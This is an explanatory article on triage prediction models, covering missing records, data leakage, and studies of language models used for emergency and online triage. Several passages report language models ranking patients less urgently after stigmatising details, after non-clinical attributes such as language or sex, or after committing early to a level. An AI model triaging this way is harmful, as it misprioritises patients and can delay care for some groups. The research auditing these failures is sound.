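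The second hospital could treat his history as unknown and use an average. If 30% of patients without records have heart disease, the averaged risk for those with an abnormal pulse is 0.3 × 15.4% + 0.7 × 3.9%, or 7.4%. About 74 of every 1,000 such patients would have a critical event, so the model would be perfectly calibrated for this group. But it would flag none of them, because 7.4% is below the threshold. About 46 of the 74 events would occur among the 300 patients with heart disease, all of whom would have triggered an alert at a hospital that had their records. Averaging would produce an alert only if more than about 53% of patients without records had the disease.

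Asking the patient can establish whether he has heart disease, which averaging cannot do. If he says he has it, his estimated risk becomes 15.4%, and if he correctly says he doesn't, it becomes 3.9%. The question is useful even when some answers are wrong. If a fifth of the 300 patients with the disease did not know about it or failed to mention it, the nurse would still identify the other 240, and the risk among everyone who answered "no" would be about 4.8%. When a patient can't answer, a relative or a packet of tablets may provide the same information.

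### When the record reflects what staff already suspected

Missing test results can mislead a model in a similar way, because staff don't order tests at random. In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), a study of 707 patients at an American hospital, every patient had a blood pressure reading. The researchers think that when a less routine laboratory test was missing, a clinician had probably judged it unnecessary.

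Sisk, Lin and colleagues explain in *Informative Presence and Observation* that the type, timing and frequency of the entries in a record can all carry information about the patient's health. Statisticians call this "informative presence". Hospitals usually draw blood early in the morning to have results ready for the ward round, so a sample taken at another hour may mean that someone was worried. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day when staff order a test can predict death, sometimes better than the result does.

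A model can look accurate because it has learned to detect what doctors and nurses already suspect. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models were given only administrative data and the care team's activity. These models came close to the published accuracy of models that had the full record, without using vital signs, laboratory results or clinical notes.

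The first Epic sepsis model, which used antibiotic orders as a predictor, is an example. The same article reports that the model's AUC was 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after staff had begun to plan treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, which is worse than chance. The second version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90 across hospitals, when researchers excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. A model can thus predict sepsis without relying heavily on those orders.

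The orders the first model used were already in the record when it made its predictions, so it did not use information from the future. But a patient who has just walked in has no orders. An empty list is mildly reassuring if a doctor has examined the patient and requested no tests, but for new arrivals it means only that nobody has examined them yet. A model trained on admitted patients may therefore lose much of its accuracy when it is installed at the triage desk.

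### How accuracy varies with the completeness of the record

Kar and colleagues measured the effect of incomplete records in older Americans with heart disease, diabetes or related conditions. They had hospital records from two networks in Massachusetts and insurance claims showing what the records had missed. They built separate models for the 20% of patients whose records were probably the most complete and for the other 80%. They tested the models on patients from the second network, none of whom had been in the training data.

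| Event within one year | AUC, most complete records | AUC, less complete records |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.849 | 0.743 |
| Heart attack or stroke | 0.802 | 0.659 |
| Major bleeding | 0.635 | 0.567 |

The two groups may also have differed in ways other than their records, and a one-year prediction is a different task from triage. Each group had its own model, so the table does not show how much accuracy a single triage model would lose on patients with little recorded history. The gaps are still wide enough that a hospital should check its own model on such patients.

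A hospital could miss this problem if it checked the model's predictions in the ordinary way, against its own records. When Kar and colleagues counted only the heart attacks and strokes in the hospital's own records, the AUC for patients with less complete records appeared to be 0.750 instead of 0.659. Those records contained only 28% of these patients' heart attacks and strokes. If the model gave a patient a low risk because her records were incomplete, and another hospital treated her heart attack, the first hospital would count the prediction as correct.

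*Temporal Cascade and Structural Modelling of EHRs for Granular Readmission Prediction* (2021) compared several models for predicting hospital readmission and found that all of them did better on patients with longer histories of visits. The comparison left out patients with only one visit, who had the least history.

Studies of triage models often exclude people with gaps in their data. Wu and colleagues dropped 126 patients, or 5.9% of those they checked for missing data, because at least one required item was absent. *Prediction of hospitalization using artificial intelligence for urgent patients* and *Prediction of Critical Care Outcome for Adult Patients Presenting to Emergency Department* also left out visits with missing triage information. This simplifies the analysis, but hospitals still have to triage such patients. Some of those excluded may have been too ill or too agitated for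 staff to take a full set of measurements, and hospitals most need to know how the model performs for these patients.

### Facts that nobody has gathered yet

In Wu and colleagues' hospital, nurses finished triage a median of eight minutes after the patient arrived. At triage, the model could not use anything staff learned later, even though researchers who open the record years afterwards can see it all together.

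Hospital databases often attach diagnoses to a whole stay without recording when doctors made them. If a developer dates them all to admission, a pneumonia that began on the fifth day appears in the record on the first. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this error in *EHR2Trace*. They used the records of 131,007 patients who had stayed in hospital for at least three days to predict who would die by the day after discharge.

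A model trained and tested on backdated diagnoses had an AUC of 0.965 six hours into the stay. The same model's AUC fell to 0.642 when it was given only the facts that would have been available at six hours. A model trained only on available facts reached 0.829. Backdating greatly inflated the test result and also produced a worse model, because training gave weight to diagnoses that would be missing in real use.

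Smaller timing errors mattered much less. The researchers trained another model that ignored the delay between taking a blood sample and receiving the result. When they tested it on available facts only, its AUC was within 0.012 of the properly trained model's. A developer with limited time should therefore deal with undated diagnoses before laboratory delays.

Even a properly trained model may need measurements over a longer period than triage allows. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024) describes a model that relied on trends in a patient's measurements over six hours. When the researchers tested it on 50,014 new hospital visits, its performance dropped by 10%. Nearly 40% of the new data came from patients with less than five hours of measurements, and 11,479 visits had only one hour, so the software could not calculate the trends.

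### Filling in, flagging or avoiding the blanks

The standard statistical remedy is imputation, which replaces a missing value with an estimate based on data from other patients. Software can do this only if the value is marked as missing, so it cannot impute a value if the database has already changed "unknown heart disease" to "no heart disease".

A crude form of imputation replaces a missing value with the average. In the invented model, that means entering 0.3 for heart disease, which gives a patient with an abnormal pulse a risk of 6.0%. This is below the true average risk of 7.4% because the formula that converts log-odds into risk is curved. Multiple imputation avoids this error by filling the blank several times with random draws and calculating a risk each time. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of COVID-19 patients,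 used five draws and suggests reporting the range of results along with the average.

The range would be more useful to a triage nurse. In the example, some draws would give 3.9% and others 15.4%, so the nurse would see that the need for an alert depends on the patient's heart history. But five draws are too few to rely on, because with a 30% chance of heart disease, there is a 17% chance that all five would come out as "no disease". When only one yes-or-no fact is missing, the software can calculate the result for both answers instead.

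Imputation also assumes that patients with missing data resemble otherwise similar patients whose data are complete. That may be false for recent migrants or for people who avoid doctors. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) adds that the method must still suit the hospital when the model is used, since the pattern of missing data may differ from that in the training records.

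Another remedy is a missingness indicator, an extra column that marks a fact as unknown. In the example, a model with this column would learn to add about 0.67 to the log-odds of patients whose heart history is unknown. This raises the estimate for a patient with an abnormal pulse from 3.9% to 7.4%, which is better but still too low to trigger the alert.

Groenwold (2020) points out in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* that a missing-data indicator is reliable only while the reasons for missing data stay the same. Suppose doctors skip a certain test when a patient looks well, and the model learns to treat a missing result as a good sign. Once doctors hear that the test is a strong predictor, they may start ordering it for almost everyone. A missing result might then mean only that the laboratory lost the sample, but the model would still lower its estimate of the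 patient's risk. The same problem could arise if a seaside hospital trained a model on healthy summer tourists with no local records, then used it in winter on homeless patients who also have none.

Developers can avoid the problem of missing history by using only what the nurse records at the desk. The Taiwanese model in *Prediction of hospitalization using artificial intelligence for urgent patients* did this and predicted admission among level 3 patients with an AUC of 0.80. Such a model treats new and regular patients alike, but partly by discarding useful facts about the regular ones. In the invented example, if 30% of patients with an abnormal pulse had heart disease, a model that used only the pulse would give them all the same 7.4%, including the man with known heart disease, who would lose his alert. A hospital could instead use the full model for patients with good records and the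 simpler one for the rest, provided that it sets and checks a threshold for each model.

Shared records can supply facts in place of estimates. Lee and colleagues recommend linking data and exchanging records between health systems, but they did not test whether this would improve predictions. Matching records to patients can also be difficult. Wu and colleagues could not link 271 of 2,518 visits across a single hospital's databases, mostly because an identifier was missing or inconsistent or no matching record existed. Shared records won't help someone who has never seen a doctor, and they can carry errors and prejudicial remarks from one hospital to another.

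Language models may not make good use of a longer file. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test of clinical decisions based on patients' records over time, found that models became less accurate and made less use of important evidence as the history they received grew longer. A short summary of current drugs and serious diagnoses might therefore help more at triage than a complete file, but researchers would need to test that.

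### Gathering the facts through conversation

Asking the patient is often the best remedy for a missing history, so software that follows the conversation at the triage desk might help. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models improve their rankings as a conversation unfolds. They gave 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations, and another 50 written by emergency clinicians, to six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each model assigned an acuity level after the first four turns, in which the patient stated the main complaint, and again at four later points.

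The researchers scored the answers with quadratic weighted kappa, which squares the size of each error. An error of one level carries a penalty of 1, two levels a penalty of 4 and four levels a penalty of 16. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the penalty expected from chance. If all five levels are equally common, someone who rates half the patients correctly and is one level out on the rest would score about 0.88.

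The models scored between 0.592 and 0.701 when given the completed written record. Every model did worse when given the conversations, and including more of the conversation did not significantly improve the scores. Removing the opening turns changed the models' rankings, but removing later turns made almost no difference. The models seemed to assign a triage level once they had the main complaint and then give little weight to what followed.

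The models could pick out the relevant facts from later in the conversation but could not combine them into the right acuity level. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs from the rest of the simulated conversations, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 signs for level 1 patients and 1.8 for level 5 patients. But in the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on.

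The researchers then let the models and three expert clinicians choose when to assign a level in 50 of the simulated conversations. The clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, although the paper's abstract gives the top of the range as 0.929. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, scored 0.295. GPT-5.5 scored 0.280 and Claude 0.215. Clinicians tended to wait until late in the conversation, while most models had assigned a level by about the halfway point.

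This gap is much larger than in most comparisons between models and clinicians, and it may not reflect the gap in a real department. The conversations were simulated from cases with known levels, so they may have contained cues that experienced clinicians recognised easily. The sample included about as many patients at level 1 as at level 3, unlike a normal waiting room. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning in the main tests, but switching it on gave only one of the smaller models a slight gain. Newer models may do better.

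*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* appears to show the opposite. Adding a dialogue to each patient's structured data cut the number of level 1 and 2 patients whom GPT-5.2 undertriaged from 274 to 22 of 400. This result would be very important if the dialogues were like real ones, but the way the researchers produced them may have revealed the correct triage level.

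An older model, GPT-4.1, wrote the dialogues from instructions that included each patient's correct acuity level and described how patients at each level should behave. A level 1 patient might be unconscious, with a bystander answering the questions, while a level 5 patient would mainly want reassurance. The instructions also called for shorter dialogues at levels 1 and 2. GPT-4.1 was not supposed to state the level, but a reader could often have guessed it from who was speaking and how they behaved.

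The researchers' own checks strengthen this suspicion. When they compared 50 dialogues with the structured records, they found no new clinical facts. About 36% of the information in the dialogues repeated the record directly, and the rest rephrased it or put it in context. If the dialogues added no facts, the improvement must have come from how GPT-4.1 presented the existing ones, and it had been given the correct level when it wrote the dialogues. The researchers conclude that the context helped the model. The biggest gain was at level 1, where the instructions were the most distinctive. GPT-5.2 identified 19 of the 200 level 1 patients without the dialogues and 186 with them.

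Using different models to write the dialogues and to rank the patients does not solve this problem, because the hints are in the text. Two emergency nurses agreed closely with the correct levels on 50 cases, but this does not rule out the problem either. They read the same dialogues, and the researchers did not ask them to rank the patients without the dialogues.

A fairer test would use recordings of real triage conversations, or dialogues written by someone who did not know the triage level. The researchers could also remove the clinical facts from the existing dialogues and see whether GPT-5.2 still guessed the level. Until someone runs such a test, the drop from 274 to 22 should not count as evidence that listening to patients makes a language model safe. The study also excluded 35,900 visits with incomplete records, about 8% of the total, so it provides little evidence about patients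 with missing data.

### When software should withhold the score

A tool can also show no score when it has too little information, leaving the nurse to use the ordinary triage scale. The screen should then display "not enough information" and list what is missing, because a nurse might take a blank space to mean low risk. A hospital that knowingly displays unreliable scores for these patients may find it harder to defend itself if one of them comes to harm.

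Records that are too thin are hard to identify automatically. Lee and colleagues built a model to identify patients whose records were reasonably complete, and it had an AUC of 0.77. They acknowledge that it cannot reliably distinguish a healthy person who seldom needs care from a sick person who gets care elsewhere. It is also unsafe to rely on a language model to determine whether it has enough information, given how early the models in Srirag and colleagues' study committed to an answer.

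Withholding scores could also be unfair. Lee and colleagues' original model wrongly classed 60% of Hispanic patients with adequate records as having inadequate ones, compared with 35% of White patients. If a hospital had used it to decide who received a triage score, Hispanic patients with adequate records would have gone without a score more often than White patients with adequate records. After the researchers adjusted the model, the error rates were 46% for Hispanic patients and 50% for White patients. The gap nearly closed, but partly because the error rate for White patients had risen.

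For a triage model with a fixed alert threshold, a narrower rule may work better. The software can calculate the risk twice, once assuming the unrecorded fact is true and once assuming it is false, and withhold the score only if the two results fall on different sides of the threshold. In the invented example, a patient with a normal pulse has a risk of 1.8% or 7.6%, depending on their heart history. Both are below the threshold, so there is no alert either way. With an abnormal pulse, the risk is 3.9% or 15.4%, which fall on different sides of the threshold, so the software should prompt the nurse to ask about heart disease before showing a score.

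## Biased records and inaccurate measurements

Recorded information can also mislead triage software. A dismissive remark may stay in a patient's record from visit to visit, and a measuring device may be wrong more often for some patients than for others. Software can flag missing entries more easily than false ones, because false entries look the same as true ones.

### Stigmatising details in the record

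Some notes describe a patient as a "drug addict", as "non-compliant" or as a "poor historian", meaning someone who gives a confused account of their illness. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* warns that staff can copy such terms from one note to the next, so people who have never met the patient keep reading them. The terms also become part of the input to any language model that ranks patients from their notes.

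In October 2026 Philip Jarrett, Andrew Jamieson and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas published a test of how such details affect a model's choices. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how the researchers used real emergency records from two hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Stanford in California. They matched patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source language models which patient should go first. When the clinical information was neutral, all three models put the patient who later deteriorated first well over half the time. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again.

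*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department caused harm in every model and at both hospitals. It switched the model's choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

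Stigmatising wording always did more damage than neutral wording, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, but this gap combines the effects of wording and content because the paired phrases did not always state the same facts. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today." Someone who injected heroin today is at greater risk of overdose or serious infection than someone on stable treatment, so a model that lowers their priority is making a medical mistake as well as reacting to tone. Another pair replaced "multiple chronic conditions" with a count of visits, which removed a reason for concern.

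The bias would probably change the models' decisions less often in a full waiting room, because a small bias matters most when two patients look equally ill. But many departments place at least half their patients at level 3, where near-ties are common. Jarrett advises hospitals to test each tool against real patients' outcomes before using it, because the size of the bias varied between models.

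### Changing one attribute at a time

The Texas test is a form of counterfactual audit. Researchers change one attribute of a patient, keep the clinical facts the same and check whether the software's output changes. They compare each case only with an altered copy of itself, so the result cannot be due to one group being sicker than another.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) audited ten open models on 352 children's emergency visits. Each model first assigned an acuity level from the clinical facts alone. The researchers then added one line of context, such as "requires interpreter at triage", and asked again. They instructed the models to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and other non-clinical facts. They dropped one model because it gave the same answer in all five repeated runs for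 only 3.7% of cases, so they could not tell bias from noise.

The table shows how often a line about race or language changed the level the other nine assigned.

| Model | Any change | Less urgent | More urgent | Change of more than one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for triage | 4.6% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 10.5% | 0.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
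| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.8% | 6.8% | 16.0% | 3.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 40.5% | 31.3% | 9.1% | 29.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.8% | 21.3% | 31.5% | 19.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.7% | 20.9% | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 71.7% | 27.4% | 44.3% | 54.9% |

The most stable model was a small one that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on triage cases. Neither size nor medical training ensured that a model was stable.

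These rates overstate bias, however, because the original case had no line of context, and adding any line might change a model's answer. Adding "English" as the patient's language changed the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B's answer for 19.0% of children, which is hard to attribute to prejudice. Comparing two versions of the line is more informative. With "English", the model lowered the urgency of 14.2% of children and raised it for 4.8%. With the need for an interpreter noted instead, it lowered the urgency of 8.8% and raised it for 17.1%. So this model did treat language as a sign of urgency, and tended to rate children who needed an interpreter as more urgent. Its results differed much less between Black and White children, with urgency lowered for 10.5% of Black children and 8.8% of White children, and raised for 8.5% and 7.1% respectively.

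Even the fine-tuned model lowered the urgency of 10.5% of children when its input described a visit on a busy night or weekend, compared with 6.5% for a weekday visit. This resembles the pressure to downgrade patients that the Emergency Nurses Association calls dangerous. Yet the model downgraded fewer children when the input described the department only as crowded than when it described the department as quiet.

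A useless model that put every child at level 3 could pass this audit, because no added line would change its answer. The researchers therefore also added facts that should matter. When they wrote that a child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case and the ordinary version did so in 85.8%. The fine-tuned model was trained partly on levels that nurses had assigned, so it may still reproduce their biases. The audit would not reveal a bias that comes from the clinical facts themselves, for example if nurses had underrated a disease that is more common in one group.

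### When an attribute should change the answer

A change in a model's answer when a patient's details change is sometimes justified. Older patients are at higher risk than younger adults with the same acuity level, so a model that ignored age would pass an audit for age bias but serve older patients badly. For this reason, Aljohani and colleagues excluded some attributes from their main measure of bias, such as whether an ambulance crew had phoned ahead, because the crew may have good grounds for concern.

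A patient's sex can change how a language model triages the same symptoms. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Qi Han Wong (2026) gave three models the same account of persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the patient's age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred 96.7% of young men to an emergency department, but only 6.7% of young women. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference disappeared at age 65.

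The models tended to attribute the young women's symptoms to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain with no known cause, but still considered a tumour or other growth in men. The condition is more common in women of childbearing age, so sex is a legitimate clue to the diagnosis. But a likely diagnosis does not rule out a dangerous one, and the models had rated the symptoms as similarly severe in both sexes. Wong concludes that software should judge urgency separately from the most probable diagnosis. The test used only one set of symptoms, but it shows that even when an audit finds a difference, a clinician has to decide whether it is justified.

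The direction of a change in urgency can also be hard to interpret. *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 teams of language models discussed copies of 120 real emergency cases. In 57 of 60 runs, the team ranked patients as more urgent when the case included the word "Black", and in the other three it made no difference. Nurses tend to rank Black patients as less urgent than they should. Only the patients' outcomes could show whether the extra urgency corrects for past undertriage or sends Black patients to the front for no medical reason and makes others wait.

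Differences in what studies count may explain why audits often find effects of race while the Texas study found no consistent harm. In a Mount Sinai study, nine models made 1.7 million recommendations about 1,000 emergency cases, each rewritten for 32 patient profiles. The models sometimes changed a patient's priority, tests or treatment for non-clinical reasons, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*. Such audits count any change, whereas the Texas researchers counted only changes that moved priority away from the patient who went on to deteriorate.

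Models can still discriminate by race after it is deleted from the notes, because other facts can stand in for it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 such facts, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and found that they led models to discriminate. Attributes can also interact, so an audit that changes only one at a time may miss a bias specific to Black women, for example. For this reason, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) looked at sex and race together.

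### How unequal care enters the outcome label

Conventional triage models can learn bias even if they process no stigmatising language, when the event they are trained to predict depends on how well the health system treated people. In the best-known example, a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used American algorithm that selected patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm used the predicted cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. As Aljohani and colleagues explain, the health system had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally ill White patients.

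Obermeyer's team then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, and in tests it removed most of the disparity. The error was in the choice of what to predict, so the team did not need a more powerful algorithm than the original, which had predicted cost well.

Triage models seldom predict cost, but those that predict admission to intensive care can also learn bias from past records. Suppose two groups each include 1,000 patients with similar symptoms, of whom 100 need intensive care. Doctors admit 90 of those patients from the first group but only 70 from the second, because they take the second group's symptoms less seriously. A model that can tell the groups apart, perhaps by postcode or insurer, would estimate a 9% chance of admission for the first group and 7% for the second. If the alert threshold were 8%, nurses would see alerts only for the first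 group.

The hospital could check the model's calibration in each group and find it perfect, because the model predicts 9% and 7%, the same rates as in the hospital's records. A fairness check cannot detect bias in a label if it uses the same label the model was trained on. Counting deaths as well as admissions would help in this example, since some of the 30 patients whom doctors failed to admit might die. A hospital can also ask doctors to review a sample of charts from each group without seeing the patient's race or what staff decided.

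A model trained on the acuity levels nurses assign also learns the disparities in those levels. Brooks (2024) describes this risk in *When Relying on Historical Data, Do Not Apply Bias from Past Decisions*.

### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

Some errors enter the data before anyone makes a judgement. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation from how much light gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs some of that light. Studies comparing the clip's readings with arterial blood samples found that it can miss low oxygen in people with darker skin, Healthcare Dive reports.

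The error also affects the diagnosis of sleep apnoea. Doctors assess the condition by counting pauses in breathing, and some methods count a pause only if the patient's oxygen falls by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which this rule identified about 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in White ones.

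A small error in an oxygen reading can change a patient's triage level. Suppose a man with dark skin arrives with pneumonia. His true oxygen saturation is 90%, but the pulse oximeter shows 93%. The nurse expects him to need blood tests and an X-ray, which makes him level 3 on the Emergency Severity Index. At decision point D of the index, a saturation below 92% would have made her consider level 2. The reading of 93% does not, and neither do his pulse of 96 and his rate of 20 breaths a minute, so he stays at level 3 and joins the longest queue.

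A triage model should be a second safeguard, but it uses the same number. Take an invented model in which a patient like this starts with log-odds of −3.2, and each point of saturation below 96% adds 0.3:

| Saturation the model receives | Log-odds | Estimated risk | Alert at a 10% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (true value) | −1.4 | 19.8% | Yes |
| 93% (clip's reading) | −2.3 | 9.1% | No |

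The nurse and the model now agree, and each seems to confirm the other although both are relying on the same faulty reading.

A model could partly correct the oximeter's error if it were given the patient's race and had learned that Black patients with a reading of 93% do worse than White patients with the same reading. A counterfactual audit would then classify this useful correction as bias. Race is also a poor guide to skin tone, and the correction would fail if staff had used the same misleading readings to decide who went to intensive care. An accurate oximeter would be better. Until hospitals have one, nurses should not rely on a reassuring reading alone when a patient is struggling to breathe.

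The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but few reported doing so. According to a study described in Sleep Review, only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries for oximeters since 2016 contained any term related to race, ethnicity or skin colour.

In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter advice in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. The agency asks manufacturers to test each device on at least 150 people in three skin-tone groups, assessing skin tone both by eye, on a ten-shade scale, and with an objective colour measurement. The FDA says devices that perform comparably across groups could carry a prominent label. It also proposes to publish a list of the oximeters it has reviewed (Undark, 2025), which would help hospitals choose what to buy.

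The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters is not yet in force, and even the final version would not be binding. In October 2026 the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for the next 12 months, below its guidance on AI-enabled devices, as Nick Paul Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The draft also excludes oximeters sold for sport or general wellness, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*. Michael Lipnick and other researchers welcomed the draft but warned that it could have unintended harmful effects unless the FDA refines it. They note in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* that the first reports of the problem are nearly 40 years old.

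### Are the tools more biased than nurses?

Supporters of triage software reply that nurses are biased too, and the evidence supports them. Nurses in the Kaiser Permanente departments undertriaged Black patients 18.5% more often than White patients and, Brooks reports, also overtriaged them 4.6% more often. If nurses undertriaged 3.2% of White patients' visits, they would have undertriaged about 3.8% of Black patients' visits, or six more per 1,000.

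Other studies suggest that the disparity depends on the complaint. *Racial/Ethnic differences in emergency department triage assignment among visits for substance use* reports that Black patients with a substance use disorder were less likely than comparable White patients to receive one of the most urgent levels. Among children with behavioural health symptoms, however, *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* reports similar undertriage rates for Black (8.3%) and White (8.5%) patients. The rates differed more by language, at 10.4% for families who preferred Spanish and 8.3% for those who preferred English. The Emergency Severity Index is not the only cause of disparities. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* cites evidence that hospitals that do not rely on it also send Black and Hispanic patients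 to less urgent areas more often than White patients with the same complaint.

These disparities are a reason to try software, but they don't show that it would do better. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign visits or departments to triage with or without the tool. They would count how many patients in each group needed urgent care but ended up at too low a level. They should use the level the nurse finally assigned, because nurses may override a low suggestion more readily for some patients than for others.

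The result could still be hard to interpret. Suppose a trial of two tools produced these rates of missed critical patients:

| Triage method | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Nurses with tool X | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Nurses with tool Y | 29% | 31% | 2 points |

Tool X misses fewer patients than tool Y in both groups, even though it widens the gap between them and tool Y narrows it. A hospital that chose tool Y to reduce inequality would therefore leave the disadvantaged group slightly worse off than tool X would. Researchers should report the rate of missed patients for each group as well as the gap.

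To have an 80% chance of detecting that tool X had widened the gap by four points, such a trial would need about 4,000 critical patients from each group with the tool and as many without it. If 2% of visits are critical and the groups are the same size, that means about 800,000 visits. The equity findings in the review by Ashour and colleagues were projections based on assumptions, not observed outcomes. A single hospital cannot supply the missing outcome data, but before any nurse sees a score, it can run a tool on its past patients and compare the rate of missed critical cases in each group.

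## Online triage before the patient reaches the hospital

A hospital can test a triage model on its past patients because it knows what happened to most of them. An online service often does not know what happened to the people it advised at home, because many of them never go to the hospital. Their outcomes also depend on what they notice, what they type and whether they follow the advice.

### From the first question to the handover

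Suppose a 52-year-old man feels tightness in his chest and opens his health service's app. He enters his age and sex, then picks his main complaint from a menu or describes it in his own words. A tool that accepts free text has to match those words to a symptom it can use. In an example from Alamoudi and colleagues, language-processing software can treat "feeling pressure in chest" as equivalent to angina, pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart.

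The app then checks for red flags, symptoms that need immediate help whatever their cause. It asks whether he is short of breath, sweating, or in pain that has spread to his arm or jaw. If he answers yes, the app should stop there and tell him to call an ambulance. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in online consultations, includes similar rules, which rank emergencies above every other goal and forbid the agent to let a patient put off seeking care while waiting for a tool's results or a referral.

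If the man reports no red flags, the app asks more questions to work out how soon he needs care. The rules in *TeleMedBench* normally allow one core question at a time, which should be the one most likely to change the decision. The app might ask this man whether the tightness comes on when he climbs stairs. A rule-based tool then assigns the urgency level that his sequence of answers leads to, while a learned tool estimates how likely each level is.

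The app might advise a patient with chest tightness to see a doctor within 24 hours, and to call an ambulance if the tightness returns while he is resting. Clinicians call the second instruction safety-netting, and it matters because he may get worse after he closes the app. If the app belongs to a health service, it also sends staff a summary of his symptoms, his history and the suggested urgency, so that a clinician can check the advice or contact him. A general chatbot usually has no staff to receive such a summary.

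### Fixed rules and learned models

Clinicians write the rules for a rule-based tool in advance, for example that chest pain with breathlessness requires an ambulance. The same answers always produce the same advice, and clinicians can correct a bad rule when they find one. But the rules do not cover combinations of symptoms that the clinicians did not foresee, and a patient who picks the wrong complaint from the menu may never see the right questions. A machine-learning tool is better at handling unusual combinations and symptoms described in the patient's own words, but a small change in wording may change its advice, and its developers may be unable to find the cause of an error.

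Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, describe rule-based software as the dominant technology for AI triage in primary care. Some services are very large, such as Rwanda's babyl, which delivered nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023. But most AI triage in general practice is still at an early stage, small or limited to particular conditions. A machine-learning model in Iceland, for example, ranks only patients with respiratory symptoms.

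The public uses learned tools on a much larger scale, mostly outside health services. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks it reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The best evidence from real patients therefore concerns a different kind of software from the one most people use.

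### The evidence from primary care

In their October 2026 review, Alamoudi and colleagues looked for studies in which real patients used AI triage tools in primary care. They found four, all of rule-based tools. Undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and overtriage from 8% to 29%, and no study attributed serious harm to a tool.

| Tool | Compared with | Sample | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
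| Omaolo symptom checker, Finland | Nurse's assessment | 877 patients | 17.2% | 29% |
| Waiting-room tablet, Canada | Physician's assessment | 581 patients | 2% | 27% of the 281 in emergency departments |
| "Should I see a doctor?" app, Netherlands | Telephone nurse's advice | 126 patients | 11% | 8% |
| COVID-19 self-triage, United States | Emergency visit within 48 hours | 16 patients who made such a visit | 12.5% | Not reported |

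The wide range in undertriage rates probably reflects differences in definitions more than differences between the tools. The Canadian researchers counted a patient as undertriaged only if the tool missed an urgent problem that could have led to harm. The Finnish figure includes all 151 patients whom the tool rated less urgent than the nurse did. The researchers still considered the advice safe for 130 of them. That leaves 21 patients, or 2.4%, whom the nurse considered urgent and the tool did not. If the studies used similar definitions, the highest and lowest rates in the review would be almost the same.

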